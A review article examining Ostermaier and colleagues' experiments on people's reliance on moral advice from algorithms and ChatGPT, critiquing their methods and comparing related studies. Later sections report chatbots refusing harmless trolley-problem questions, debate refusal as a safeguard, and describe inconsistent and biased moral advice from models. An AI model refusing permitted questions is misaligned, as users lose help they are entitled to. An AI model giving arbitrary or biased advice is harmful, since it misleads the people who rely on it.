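# Andreas Ostermaier's research on reliance on machine moral advice, and its critics

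## What Ostermaier claims about machine moral advice

Andreas Ostermaier is an accounting scholar who also studies how people respond to moral advice from machines. He was an associate professor at the University of Southern Denmark until Zeppelin University (2024) appointed him to its chair of sustainability accounting and controlling. His research on moral advice is joint work with Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl, both now at the University of Hohenheim.

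The team ran its first experiments in March 2021. Participants read, for example, about a recruiter who must choose between a friend and a more suitable stranger, and an algorithm advised them on whether favouring the friend was acceptable. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the team began studying its advice. Most of this work consists of vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented scenario and say what they would do or judge right. All three researchers are named on the papers, so readers cannot tell which ideas are Ostermaier's own. Jørgensen (2023) interviewed him alone for the University of Southern Denmark's website in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, and he is blunter there than the team is in its papers.

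### Four claims

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl argue that moral advice from a machine influences people even though nothing qualifies the machine to give it. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they call ChatGPT a "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used in 2021 for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. The team has two complaints behind this label. The first is that ChatGPT's advice is inconsistent. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), they put the same moral question to ChatGPT in several wordings and got opposite answers. The second, more basic complaint is that a chatbot has no convictions and, as Ostermaier says in the interview, cannot take responsibility for what its users decide. Better engineering can fix the inconsistency.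 The team grants in the 2023 paper that consistent advice could improve people's moral judgment, and by the time of the 2025 paper ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the question it had been asked in 2023. Their position therefore depends on the complaint about responsibility, which no software update can resolve.

The team thinks people should always know when they are dealing with a bot, but that disclosure does little to protect them. Disclosure here means telling users that their advice comes from a machine, and also how its makers built it, for instance whose judgments it learned from. In the preprint of *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) write that transparency is "often touted but seems ineffective". The team's slides for a September 2023 seminar, *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023), are milder, calling transparency necessary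 but not sufficient.

The same slides describe the human in the loop, a person who checks or corrects a machine's decisions, as "a placebo rather than a panacea". The team objects that this person's presence makes everybody feel better while the machine makes most of the decisions. Two papers support this claim, but they describe rather different failures. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) worry about credulity, since a supervisor who readily follows bad advice will not catch errors. In *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), they describe opportunism, in which participants who could have corrected a machine's bad decisions took advantage of them. Teaching people how AI works might plausibly cure credulity, but it is much less clear why it would cure opportunism.

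The team nonetheless recommends teaching users, largely because it sees problems with the alternative. Developers could train chatbots to decline moral questions, but everyday dilemmas are many and subtle, a chatbot may fail to recognise one, and a naïve user would never notice. People also find ways around a chatbot's rules. Krügel and colleagues therefore call it risky for users to leave the problem to chatbots and their programmers, and Ostermaier says in the interview that trying to make a chatbot perfectly safe might only produce a boring and useless one. The team wants users to have digital literacy, which means understanding how AI systems work and where they fail well enough to question their output. The 2025 paper adds ethical literacy, which means having well-considered moral convictions of one's own. Ostermaier suggests asking the chatbot for the cons once it has given the pros,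 trying a second bot, looking things up, maybe talking to other people, and starting to teach all this at school. In 2023 the team left the question of how to improve digital literacy to future research, so this fourth claim is a recommendation, while the others are at least partly findings.

Krügel and colleagues also revise their explanation in the 2025 paper, concluding that AI did not create people's susceptibility to moral advice. They argue that people in a dilemma want an easy way out and take whatever advice is available, from a bot or a person, and that chatbots aggravate the problem by making advice available to everyone. This is a weaker criticism of machines than a title about zombies would suggest. It also makes the comparison between machine and human advice important.

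### The assumption about trust in official guidelines

The team was writing against a view it found in official documents on AI ethics. One of these was the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of independent experts wrote for the European Commission and released in April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). The passage on the team's seminar slides describes trustworthiness as "a prerequisite for people and societies to develop, deploy and use AI systems". The expert group warned that unless AI systems are demonstrably worthy of trust, people might be slow to adopt them and society would lose the benefits.

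Krügel and colleagues distinguish the moral demand that AI be trustworthy, which they do not dispute, from the prediction that people will withhold their trust until AI has shown itself trustworthy. In 2022 they saw little evidence for the prediction. If it were true, distrust would limit the harm a badly made adviser could do, because people would ignore it. If it is false, people will follow bad advisers as well as good ones, and the danger is too much reliance, whereas the concern behind the guidelines was too little.

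This criticism is fair, but it applies to only part of what the team quotes. In the quoted sentence, the expert group named two dangers, "unwanted consequences" and low uptake, and only low uptake depends on users being suspicious. Evidence that people overtrust AI strengthens the worry about unwanted consequences. The slides also quote a 2021 text from the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, but the quoted lines list properties that a trustworthy system must have, such as accuracy, privacy and security, and contain no prediction about how users will behave.

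### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The expectation that people distrust machines comes from earlier research. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often forecast better than experts, and that experts tend to dislike this finding. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reluctance to trust algorithms and proposed a cause for it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015).

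Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They received real data on past students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each student's class rank. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Before a practice round of fifteen students, the participants were randomly split into four groups. One group saw how the model's forecasts turned out, one saw how their own did, one saw both, and one skipped the round. Everybody then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

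People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. This cost them money, because human forecasts contained 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's on the student task and 90 to 97 percent more on a second task about airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better over the practice round. Even these people chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Watching humans make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on humans. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore established that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. They did not show a general dislike of machine advice, although other researchers have often cited them as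 evidence of one.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, went looking for the general dislike and found the reverse. In their first experiment 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound off the truth. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people, and both descriptions were accurate, since averaging is a very simple algorithm. Logg and colleagues measured how far each participant moved:

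$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{second guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

If a participant first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 152, they have moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45. That was the average weight when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. There was a similar gap for forecasts of pop songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and of whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues described the matchmaking experiment to 119 researchers and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers predicted aversion to the algorithm.

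The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in the 2019 experiments never saw the algorithm fail, and Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. Most of the 2015 participants chose between a model and themselves, and people give too little weight to almost any adviser when the alternative is their own opinion. When Logg and colleagues offered participants that choice, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

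The team uses the two terms in their now fairly settled sense. Algorithm aversion is giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a human, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more. Neither founding paper dealt with moral advice. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral advice is closer to the 2019 situation, because people seldom get feedback on it and find it hard to agree that it was mistaken. But the weight-guessing task had a right answer, so Logg and colleagues could say that moving further toward 163 pounds was wise. In a moral dilemma, the size of the movement doesn't show whether people moved too far. To call the movement overtrust, the team needs its separate argument that the machine should not be giving moral advice.

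### Following a machine and following it as much as a person

Evidence that people follow a machine's moral advice does not establish that they follow it as much as a human's. Suppose that 100 people read a machine's advice in favour of an act and 60 of them then approve of it, while another 100 read the machine's advice against the act and only 30 approve. The machine's influence is the difference of 30 percentage points, so people do follow its advice. Whether they follow it as much as a human's depends on how large the difference is between two further groups who get identical advice under a person's name.

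| Adviser | Approve after advice in favour | Approve after advice against | Influence | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60% | 30% | 30 points | People follow the machine |
| Human, if stronger | 75% | 15% | 60 points | Algorithm aversion |
| Human, if equal | 60% | 30% | 30 points | Neither |
| Human, if weaker | 50% | 40% | 10 points | Algorithm appreciation |

The machine's row is the same throughout. Algorithm aversion can therefore exist even when a machine sways a great many people, and anyone worried about bad advice should probably care more about the 30 points than about the comparison.

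The comparison between machine and human advice is also much less precise. With 100 people per group, the machine's influence of 30 points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it is clearly above zero. The difference between the machine's influence and the human's has a margin of about 19 points, because it combines the noise from four groups. Even if the two influences were equal in the sample, the human's true influence could be anywhere from 11 to 49 points when the machine's is 30. Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't show that people treat the two advisers alike. The team mostly words this carefully in its results sections, but less carefully in the slides and the interview.

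### The trolley problem

The team chose the trolley problem for its ChatGPT studies because people's usual answers to it are well known. Philippa Foot introduced the problem into philosophy in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed it in the following decade. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch version, you can divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill the stranger.

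Most people favour hitting the switch but oppose pushing the stranger, even though the numbers of lives saved and lost are the same. The team's own 2022 data show similar support for the switch. Krügel and colleagues asked about it as a side question after the main experiment, and between 84 and 92 percent of participants in every group said they would divert the trolley. Utilitarians, who want the best outcome for the greatest number, tend to accept the sacrifice in both cases. Followers of Kant object to the bridge case in particular, because pushing the stranger uses a human being merely as a brake, but they have more room for doubt about the switch.

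In the interview, Ostermaier calls the bridge dilemma the tougher of the two and says that ChatGPT's advice swayed participants more there. He suspects that people rely on advice when they are unsure. That could be true even though a clear majority usually rejects pushing the stranger, because those verdicts do not measure how sure people are of their answers.

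## The team's vignette experiments

### A friend or a stranger

*Zombies in the Loop?* tested the prediction that people withhold trust from a machine until it has earned it. Krügel and colleagues recruited 2,017 US residents online and analysed the 1,593 who answered a comprehension question correctly. Some participants played a recruiter choosing between a friend and a more suitable stranger. Others played a prosecutor deciding whether to raid a friend's suspicious firm or a stranger's, or a health official with one place to give on a kidney waiting list. An adviser told them either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was not. They then marked their decision on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger), knowing that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice.

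The team varied what participants knew about the adviser. In the table, influence is the difference between the average answers after the two opposite pieces of advice. The team also counted every answer below 50 as a decision for the friend.

| Adviser | Influence (points out of 100) | Chose friend after advice against | Chose friend after advice in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16 | 23% | 43% |
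| Algorithm modelled on impartial humans | 13 | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11 | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 18 | 15% | 36% |
| Human convict | under 2 | 28% | 27% |

The three algorithms swayed people to a similar extent, with differences within the margin of error. This is the team's best evidence that telling people how a machine's makers built it does little to protect them. The comparison between the impartial human and the matching algorithm is less informative. The human's influence was about 3 points larger, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be twice the algorithm's influence or rather less than the algorithm's.

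The most striking result is that participants ignored a convict's advice but followed an algorithm that imitated convicts. This result also has the weakest design behind it. Krügel and colleagues collected all the answers about the algorithm before any about the human convict. They randomly assigned which advice participants received, but not which adviser, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The groups did differ in sex, as about 64 percent of those advised by the convict were men, compared with 40 percent of those advised by the algorithm.

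Sex alone can't plausibly explain the result. The gap in influence is 16 points and the gap in the share of men is 23 percentage points, so for sex to account for the whole difference, the advice would have to move men about 70 points less than women. When the team controlled for sex, age and several attitudes, a gap of 14 points remained. But the imbalance suggests that the two runs reached different kinds of people, who may also have differed in ways nobody measured. The advisers were also described differently, with the human as a single convict and the algorithm as imitating more than one. A participant could reasonably dismiss one criminal's opinion and still give some credit to a pattern across many.

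Krügel and colleagues suggested another reason why people might follow an algorithm they know nothing about. Advice relieves the burden of choosing between friendship and duty, so people may simply assume that the adviser is sound. The team had no direct evidence for this in 2022 but later adopted a version of it as their main explanation.

### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

The algorithms in these stories gave verdicts without reasons, whereas ChatGPT could give arguments for its advice. Krügel and colleagues collected its contradictory answers on 14 December 2022 by asking, in a new conversation each time, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They kept three answers in favour and three against. These show that ChatGPT could contradict itself, but the team does not report how often it gave each kind of answer.

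Wording has continued to matter with later models. Krügel, Uhl and their colleague Pfeffer reported in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas had become more utilitarian from one version to the next. Himmelreich reran the comparison in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) and concluded that the older model, GPT-4o, had been refusing to answer the switch dilemma rather than opposing the sacrifice. The refusals came when the question began "Should I". When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, GPT-4o favoured it 99 percent of the time.

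A week after collecting the answers, the team showed them to participants. Each person read one answer with either the switch or the bridge dilemma, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. Half the descriptions attributed the answer to ChatGPT, described as "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". The others attributed the same text to a moral adviser and removed all references to ChatGPT. The experiment therefore compares two labels on the same text, and a real human adviser might have written something quite different. Participants approved of the sacrifice significantly more often when the answer argued for it, under both labels and in both dilemmas.

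### The excluded participants

The team recruited 1,851 people for this experiment but analysed only 767 (41 percent). After giving their judgment, participants had to identify who had advised them and what the advice was, and the team excluded everyone who got either question wrong. It had announced this rule in advance, so it did not choose the rule to suit the results. *To be or not to be in the sample?*, a paper on experiments in accounting, Ostermaier's discipline, describes a disagreement over excluding participants in this way. Some researchers recommend it because it increases statistical power, while others warn that it endangers randomisation.

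The advice itself may affect who passes the checks, which could make it appear to have influence when it has none. People may remember advice better when they agree with it, or guess that the adviser shared their view. Suppose that ChatGPT's advice has no influence, and that 43 percent of people approve of pushing the stranger whatever they read. Suppose also that 57 percent of those who agree with the advice pass the checks, but only 25 percent of those who disagree do. Of 1,000 people advised to push, 245 approve and pass, while 143 disapprove and pass, so approval among those who pass is 63 percent. Of 1,000 people advised not to push, 108 approve and pass, while 325 disapprove and pass, so approval among those who pass is 25 percent.

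The team found exactly these percentages for ChatGPT in the bridge dilemma, and the overall pass rate in the example is also 41 percent. So exclusion could in principle produce the whole effect. It probably did not, because agreement would have to more than double a person's chance of passing, or multiply it by about three and a half for the moral adviser's figures. The 2022 study excluded only about 20 percent of its recruits and still found influence, and its exclusions did not create any influence for the convict. But some of the 2023 effect may well be an artefact. An analysis of all 1,851 recruits would have avoided the problem, though it would have included people who had not paid attention.

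### Whether naming ChatGPT weakens its advice

In the bridge dilemma, 72 percent of participants approved of pushing the stranger when a moral adviser had recommended it, and 17 percent when the adviser had opposed it. With ChatGPT named as the source, the figures were 63 and 25 percent. The gap was 55 points for the moral adviser and 38 for ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues call the two effects "almost the same" because the 17-point difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

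That p-value means that if the label made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about five in 100 such experiments. This is weak evidence that the label matters, and shouldn't be read as evidence that it doesn't. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so naming ChatGPT could have reduced the influence of its advice by anywhere from 0 to 34 points.

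The team's next experiment, in May 2023, included two more comparisons on the bridge dilemma, and ChatGPT's influence was smaller in both, by 14 and 5 points. Averaging the three gaps, with more weight on the larger samples, gives about 11 points with a margin of about 8. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded percentages, and there was no sign of a gap in the switch dilemma (p = 0.622). Still, it suggests that naming ChatGPT weakens its advice somewhat when the question is whether to push the stranger. The remaining influence is large, between 38 and 54 points, so the team's claim that disclosure does not make people immune to the advice stands, but "almost the same" is too strong.

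These experiments also differ from disclosure in ordinary life. When the source is hidden, a user normally sees unlabelled text, but the comparison group here saw text attributed to a moral adviser, and that label may itself have made the advice more influential. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which AI-labelled arguments persuaded people less than identical human-labelled ones, especially when the human was an expert. Other studies in the survey found that the AI label reduced persuasion little or not at all.

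*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) included an unlabelled condition, which the team's experiments lacked. Its messages about public policies moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on persuasion. The study is a closer test of disclosure than the team's own, although it used policy messages rather than moral advice.

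Some evidence points the other way. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) paired a columnist's advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist with GPT-4's advice on the same dilemmas. Participants found GPT-4's advice more useful in 53.7 percent of cases when they did not know the sources and in 46.8 percent when they did, a significant difference. But the study measured what people thought of the advice, not whether it changed their judgment of the dilemma. Disclosing the source may lower people's opinion of advice without doing much to reduce its influence on them.

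Disclosure might also work better on people who know what it implies. An expert commentary from Science Media Centre España pointed out that the team did not report how well participants understood the way ChatGPT produces answers. Many of them probably knew very little, since ChatGPT had been out for only three weeks.

### Whether users underestimate the influence

Ostermaier told the University of Southern Denmark that the finding that most interested the team was that users do not realise how much ChatGPT influences them. After judging the dilemma, participants were asked whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80 percent said yes. The team used these answers to work out what judgment each participant said they would have made alone. These hypothetical judgments still depended on which advice participants had read, in both dilemmas and under both labels,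 so participants could not fully subtract its influence. The effect was significantly smaller than in the actual judgments only for the moral adviser in the bridge dilemma.

The 80 percent is less damning than it looks. ChatGPT's advice needs to have changed the judgment of only about 19 percent of its readers to produce an influence of 38 points, since the advice in favour accounts for part of the gap and the advice against for the rest. If about 20 percent admitted to a change, that is roughly the right number, but the wrong people seem to have admitted it. For the gap to persist, people who rejected the advice must have said that they would otherwise have judged differently about as often as people who followed it. Many of these answers may have been noise.

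The wording of the question may have contributed. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people asked how information changed their attitude often report the attitude itself instead. Asking what they would have thought without the information greatly reduced this bias. The team's question falls between the two formats, because it mentions the situation without advice but asks whether the judgment would have been the same. Someone with a firm opinion might say yes to express how firm it is.

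Exclusion could produce the same pattern. If the checks mostly kept people who agreed with the advice anyway, those people would be right that it had not changed their judgment, and their hypothetical judgments would still differ according to the advice. So the team has good reason to distrust people's own accounts of being influenced, but it has not measured how far they underestimate the influence. The evidence that people see themselves as less susceptible than others is more direct. In the same study, 80 percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice, but only 67 percent thought the others would have.

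### Advice without an argument

ChatGPT's arguments were an obvious possible explanation for its influence. In May 2023 the team took two of ChatGPT's old answers, one for the sacrifice and one against, and made a second version of each with only the recommendation. All participants faced the bridge dilemma. As before, the team analysed only those who could identify both the adviser and the advice, who numbered 1,269. Krügel and colleagues found the following rates of approval for pushing the stranger.

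| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Under both labels, influence was slightly higher without the argument, and given the margin of error, the argument could have added at most about 3 points on average. This null result is much more informative than the one about naming ChatGPT. However, the arguments were rather thin, and the team itself had described them as "not particularly deep", so a better argument might have persuaded more people.

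### From authority to escape

The team first attributed ChatGPT's influence to its authority. Krügel and colleagues titled their January 2023 preprint *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, although the experiment had not asked participants how much authority they thought ChatGPT had. They changed the title before the article came out in April. In the May 2023 experiment they did ask, and participants rated ChatGPT's authority 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6 and the moral adviser's 2.91. People therefore followed ChatGPT's advice for some reason other than seeing it as a moral authority.

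The team reasons that if neither the argument nor the adviser's standing explains the advice's influence, the dilemma itself must. It thus replaced a claim about ChatGPT's authority with one about people's wish to escape a hard choice. The new claim fits poorly with the 2022 result that people did not take a convict's advice.

The team reached this explanation by ruling out alternatives, but did not rule them out completely. Even the moral adviser was rated below the midpoint of the scale, so the experiment compared two advisers with low authority. The modest difference in their authority went with a modest difference in influence, which is roughly what one would expect if authority matters. The team also did not vary the difficulty of the choice or measure how much it distressed people. The stronger influence of advice in the bridge dilemma in 2023 is some evidence that difficulty matters,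 but the two dilemmas also differ in other ways. Participants might also have taken the advice as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Wolff takes a similar view to the team's in a doctoral dissertation, describing AI advice as a shortcut that saves effort, but also found that people revised their decisions more when they considered the advice helpful.

Krügel and colleagues also found that, among participants who followed the advice, those who got it from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who got the same text from a moral adviser (4.31 versus 3.79 with the argument, and 3.49 versus 3.13 without). The team interprets this to mean that people who have followed an adviser without authority compensate afterwards by persuading themselves that the advice was good.

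The team assigned the labels at random, but participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice. People who respect a moral adviser may follow advice that does not convince them, whereas people who lack that respect for ChatGPT may follow its advice only when it seems plausible. People who followed ChatGPT's advice would then give higher ratings without any rationalisation. Krügel and colleagues reply that reverse causation would require randomisation to have failed. That would be true if they compared everyone who saw each label, but not if they compared only those who followed the advice.

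When the advice came with an argument, its average plausibility rating among all participants was 3.95 for ChatGPT and 3.76 for the moral adviser, a much smaller gap than among followers. People who rejected the advice must therefore have rated it at about 3.1 when it came from ChatGPT and 3.7 when it came from the moral adviser. So followers found ChatGPT's advice considerably more plausible than non-followers did, while the two groups hardly differed on the moral adviser's. Selection would produce this pattern, but rationalisation could too, if people who rejected ChatGPT's advice also talked themselves into finding it implausible. Collecting the plausibility ratings before the judgments would help to tell the two explanations apart.

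The team worded some of its claims more cautiously before publication. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl published the study in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026 as *Justification optional*. Its subtitle says that ChatGPT's advice "can still influence" judgments about moral dilemmas, while the title of the January 2025 preprint says that the advice "drives" them. The preprint's abstract says that advice offers "a cheap way to escape from a moral dilemma", and the published abstract says that it "might offer users an easy way". Chatbots "exacerbate" the problem in the preprint and "may exacerbate" it in the published version. The more cautious wording suits an explanation that the experiment did not test directly. The result about arguments needed no softening, and the published abstract still states plainly that users "did not accept reasoned more readily than unreasoned advice".

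## Oversight, refusals and user training as safeguards

### A human who can correct a machine

In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel and colleagues replaced vignettes with decisions that had real payoffs. They used a power-to-take game, whose rules Ostermaier and colleagues set out in their seminar slides. In the basic game, player A has 10 units of money and player B decides how many of them to take. The team then added an algorithm that also makes a request. If B requests x and the algorithm requests y, only the smaller request takes effect:

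$$\text{B takes } \min(x, y) \qquad \text{A keeps } 10 - \min(x, y)$$

Whichever of the two requests less therefore protects player A from the other.

The order of the requests determines who can correct whom. When the machine corrects the human, B and the algorithm make their requests at the same time, so B does not know whether the algorithm will limit the amount. The team compared this with a version in which another person, player C, takes the algorithm's place. When the human corrects the machine, the algorithm goes first and B responds. Suppose the algorithm requests 8. If B requests 5, B takes 5 and A keeps 5. If B requests 8 or more, B takes 8 and A keeps 2.

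Krügel and colleagues found that player B behaved much the same whether the corrective was a machine or a person. B's request was also no different when B did not know whether the algorithm would hold the amount down. But when B was the corrective and knew that the algorithm would not interfere, B requested more instead of protecting player A.

Greed alone can't explain this, because B is already free to take everything in the basic game, and a request for 5 has the same effect there as it does after an algorithm has requested 8. Seeing the algorithm's request must have changed how B felt about taking the money. It may have made a large share look normal, or let B feel that the machine had taken the money.

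It is less clear that the machine matters. None of the set-ups on the team's slides has B respond to a large request from another person. People might exploit a greedy human partner just as readily, in which case the experiment is about accomplices in general and its result doesn't depend on the partner being an algorithm.

The game also tests B's motives rather than B's vigilance. B doesn't need to detect anything, because the algorithm's request is in plain view, and B keeps the money. B is like a sales manager whose bonus grows when the pricing software overcharges customers, whereas a doctor who checks a program's reading of a scan gains nothing from a mistake. The team's description of human oversight as a placebo covers both cases, so the team needs evidence from elsewhere about overseers who have no reason to let errors through.

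Such evidence exists, at least for questions with right answers. In an online experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions made them more willing to use it but made the final predictions less accurate. People were less likely to step in when the recommendations were at their worst. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials, made up of 20.8 percent where it was correct and 9.7 percent where it was wrong. Even if they had found the right answer every time they overrode wrong advice, they would have been right in only 63.9 percent of trials (75 − 20.8 + 9.7), so the AI alone would have done better. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good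 advice from bad.

Krügel and colleagues propose reversing the roles, so that the human decides and the machine corrects. Their results give this some support. Player B did not request more when an algorithm might hold the amount down, so adding the algorithm could only help player A. But correction is easy in this game because a smaller request is always kinder to A. There is no such ranking when a recruiter chooses between a friend and a stranger, and a machine that overruled the recruiter would need a moral standard, which the team denies chatbots have. The proposal therefore suits rules that people have already agreed on, such as an expense limit, much better than it suits moral dilemmas.

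### Advice to lie for money

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, also let people profit from misconduct, but their machine only gave advice. They asked 1,817 participants to roll a die in private and report the result. Reports determined pay, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six, although only one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could check individual reports, but honest ones average about 3.5 in a large group, so a higher average reveals lying.

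Most participants first read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. People wrote some of these texts, and the language model GPT-J generated the others after training on the human ones. The experiment compared real human advice with real machine advice, whereas the team's ChatGPT experiments presented the same text under two different labels.

| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
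| Honest, from AI | 4.00 |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 |
| Dishonest, from AI, with the source disclosed | 4.61 |

Dishonest advice from the AI raised the average reported roll by 0.61, worth about 30 pence a roll. Honest advice had no detectable effect, although people who received no advice were already lying and so could have become more honest. Participants guessed whether a person or a machine had written their advice no better than chance.

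Disclosing the source had no detectable effect. Given the margin of error, it could have lowered the average by at most 0.24, or about 40 percent of the effect of the AI's dishonest advice. But Leib and colleagues told the undisclosed groups that there was a 50 percent chance that an AI had written the text. Disclosure might matter more to people who had never considered that possibility.

These results fit well with those of the power-to-take game, because in both experiments people accepted a machine's permission to do what earned them more money. Participants who knew the source of their advice rated lying as more justifiable after dishonest advice than after honest advice (41 versus 28 out of 100). The results fit less well with the team's later explanation that people follow any advice that gets them out of a hard choice, because honest advice would also have done that. But the die-roll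 task is more of a temptation than a dilemma, and people may use advice differently in the two situations.

### The argument against relying on refusals

Krügel and colleagues believe that chatbots should not give moral advice because they are not moral agents. Their argument against relying on refusals has three premises:

1. A chatbot will miss some everyday dilemmas, and a naïve user won't notice.
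2. Users can get around a chatbot's rules.
3. Moral questions are part of so many everyday decisions that a chatbot which declined them all would be, as Krügel and colleagues put it in the 2025 preprint, "fairly useless".

Good evidence supports the first premise. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, OpenAI's model o1-mini refused outright to answer 33.1 percent of requests about pushing the stranger off the bridge, but only 0.1 percent of requests about hitting the switch. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl think that restrictions on violent content caused most of the refusals. Such restrictions will not catch nonviolent moral questions, such as whether to hire a friend.

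Users may need no ingenuity to get around a refusal. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies. The chatbots occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences. When that happened, the researchers sent a standard follow-up request to choose one of the options, and got an answer.

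Even so, the premises don't show that refusals are a poor safeguard. A chatbot that misses some dilemmas still protects users in the cases it recognises. Someone who insists on an answer after a refusal has at least been warned, and is hardly the naïve user of the first premise. The third premise applies only to a chatbot that declines and says nothing more. The team's own 2023 paper describes a better reply, which gives arguments on both sides and a caveat.

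The team later found that bare recommendations sway people as much as reasoned ones. This suggests that a reply with arguments but no recommendation would sway people much less, which makes this alternative more attractive. The team has not tested such a reply, though doing so would only require adding one condition to the experiment it has already run twice.

### How current chatbots answer moral questions

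Krügel and colleagues also rely on the premise that a chatbot's advice is arbitrary. In the 2025 preprint they call it "eventually random" and compare following it to tossing "a potentially unfair coin". This description fit the contradictory answers they collected in December 2022 reasonably well, but it fits later models badly.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports 129,156 judgments of everyday conflicts by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Superficial rewording changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, about the same share as changed when the same question was repeated. Telling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. The unstable verdicts were mostly about morally ambiguous cases. The changes were not random, but the sensitivity to viewpoint is a problem in practice because people who ask for advice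 usually tell their own side of the story.

Newer models' verdicts also change little when scenarios are reworded. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Every model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine pairs, although ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

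Other tests still find contradictions, and how consistent a chatbot looks depends heavily on what the researchers vary. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that models contradicted themselves in from almost none to 78 percent of cases when only the framing of the prompt changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers could depend on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

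Some of the inconsistency is predictable. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes four studies by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who compared people with models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so reversing a question could reverse the advice. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The version of Meta's Llama model trained as a chatbot had these biases, but a version without that training did not, which suggests that developers introduce them while trying to make the models behave well.

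A stable bias may be worse than randomness when millions of people ask the same chatbot. Random advice pushes some users one way and some the other, so much of its effect on overall opinion cancels out. In the team's 2022 data on the bridge dilemma, 63 percent approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT advised it and 25 percent when ChatGPT advised against it. Average approval would be 44 percent if ChatGPT chose between the two at random with equal odds, but 25 percent if it always advised against pushing. So even if the team dropped its claim that the advice is arbitrary, it would still have reason to worry, particularly about its preprint's point that chatbots give their developers considerable power over users' moral judgments.

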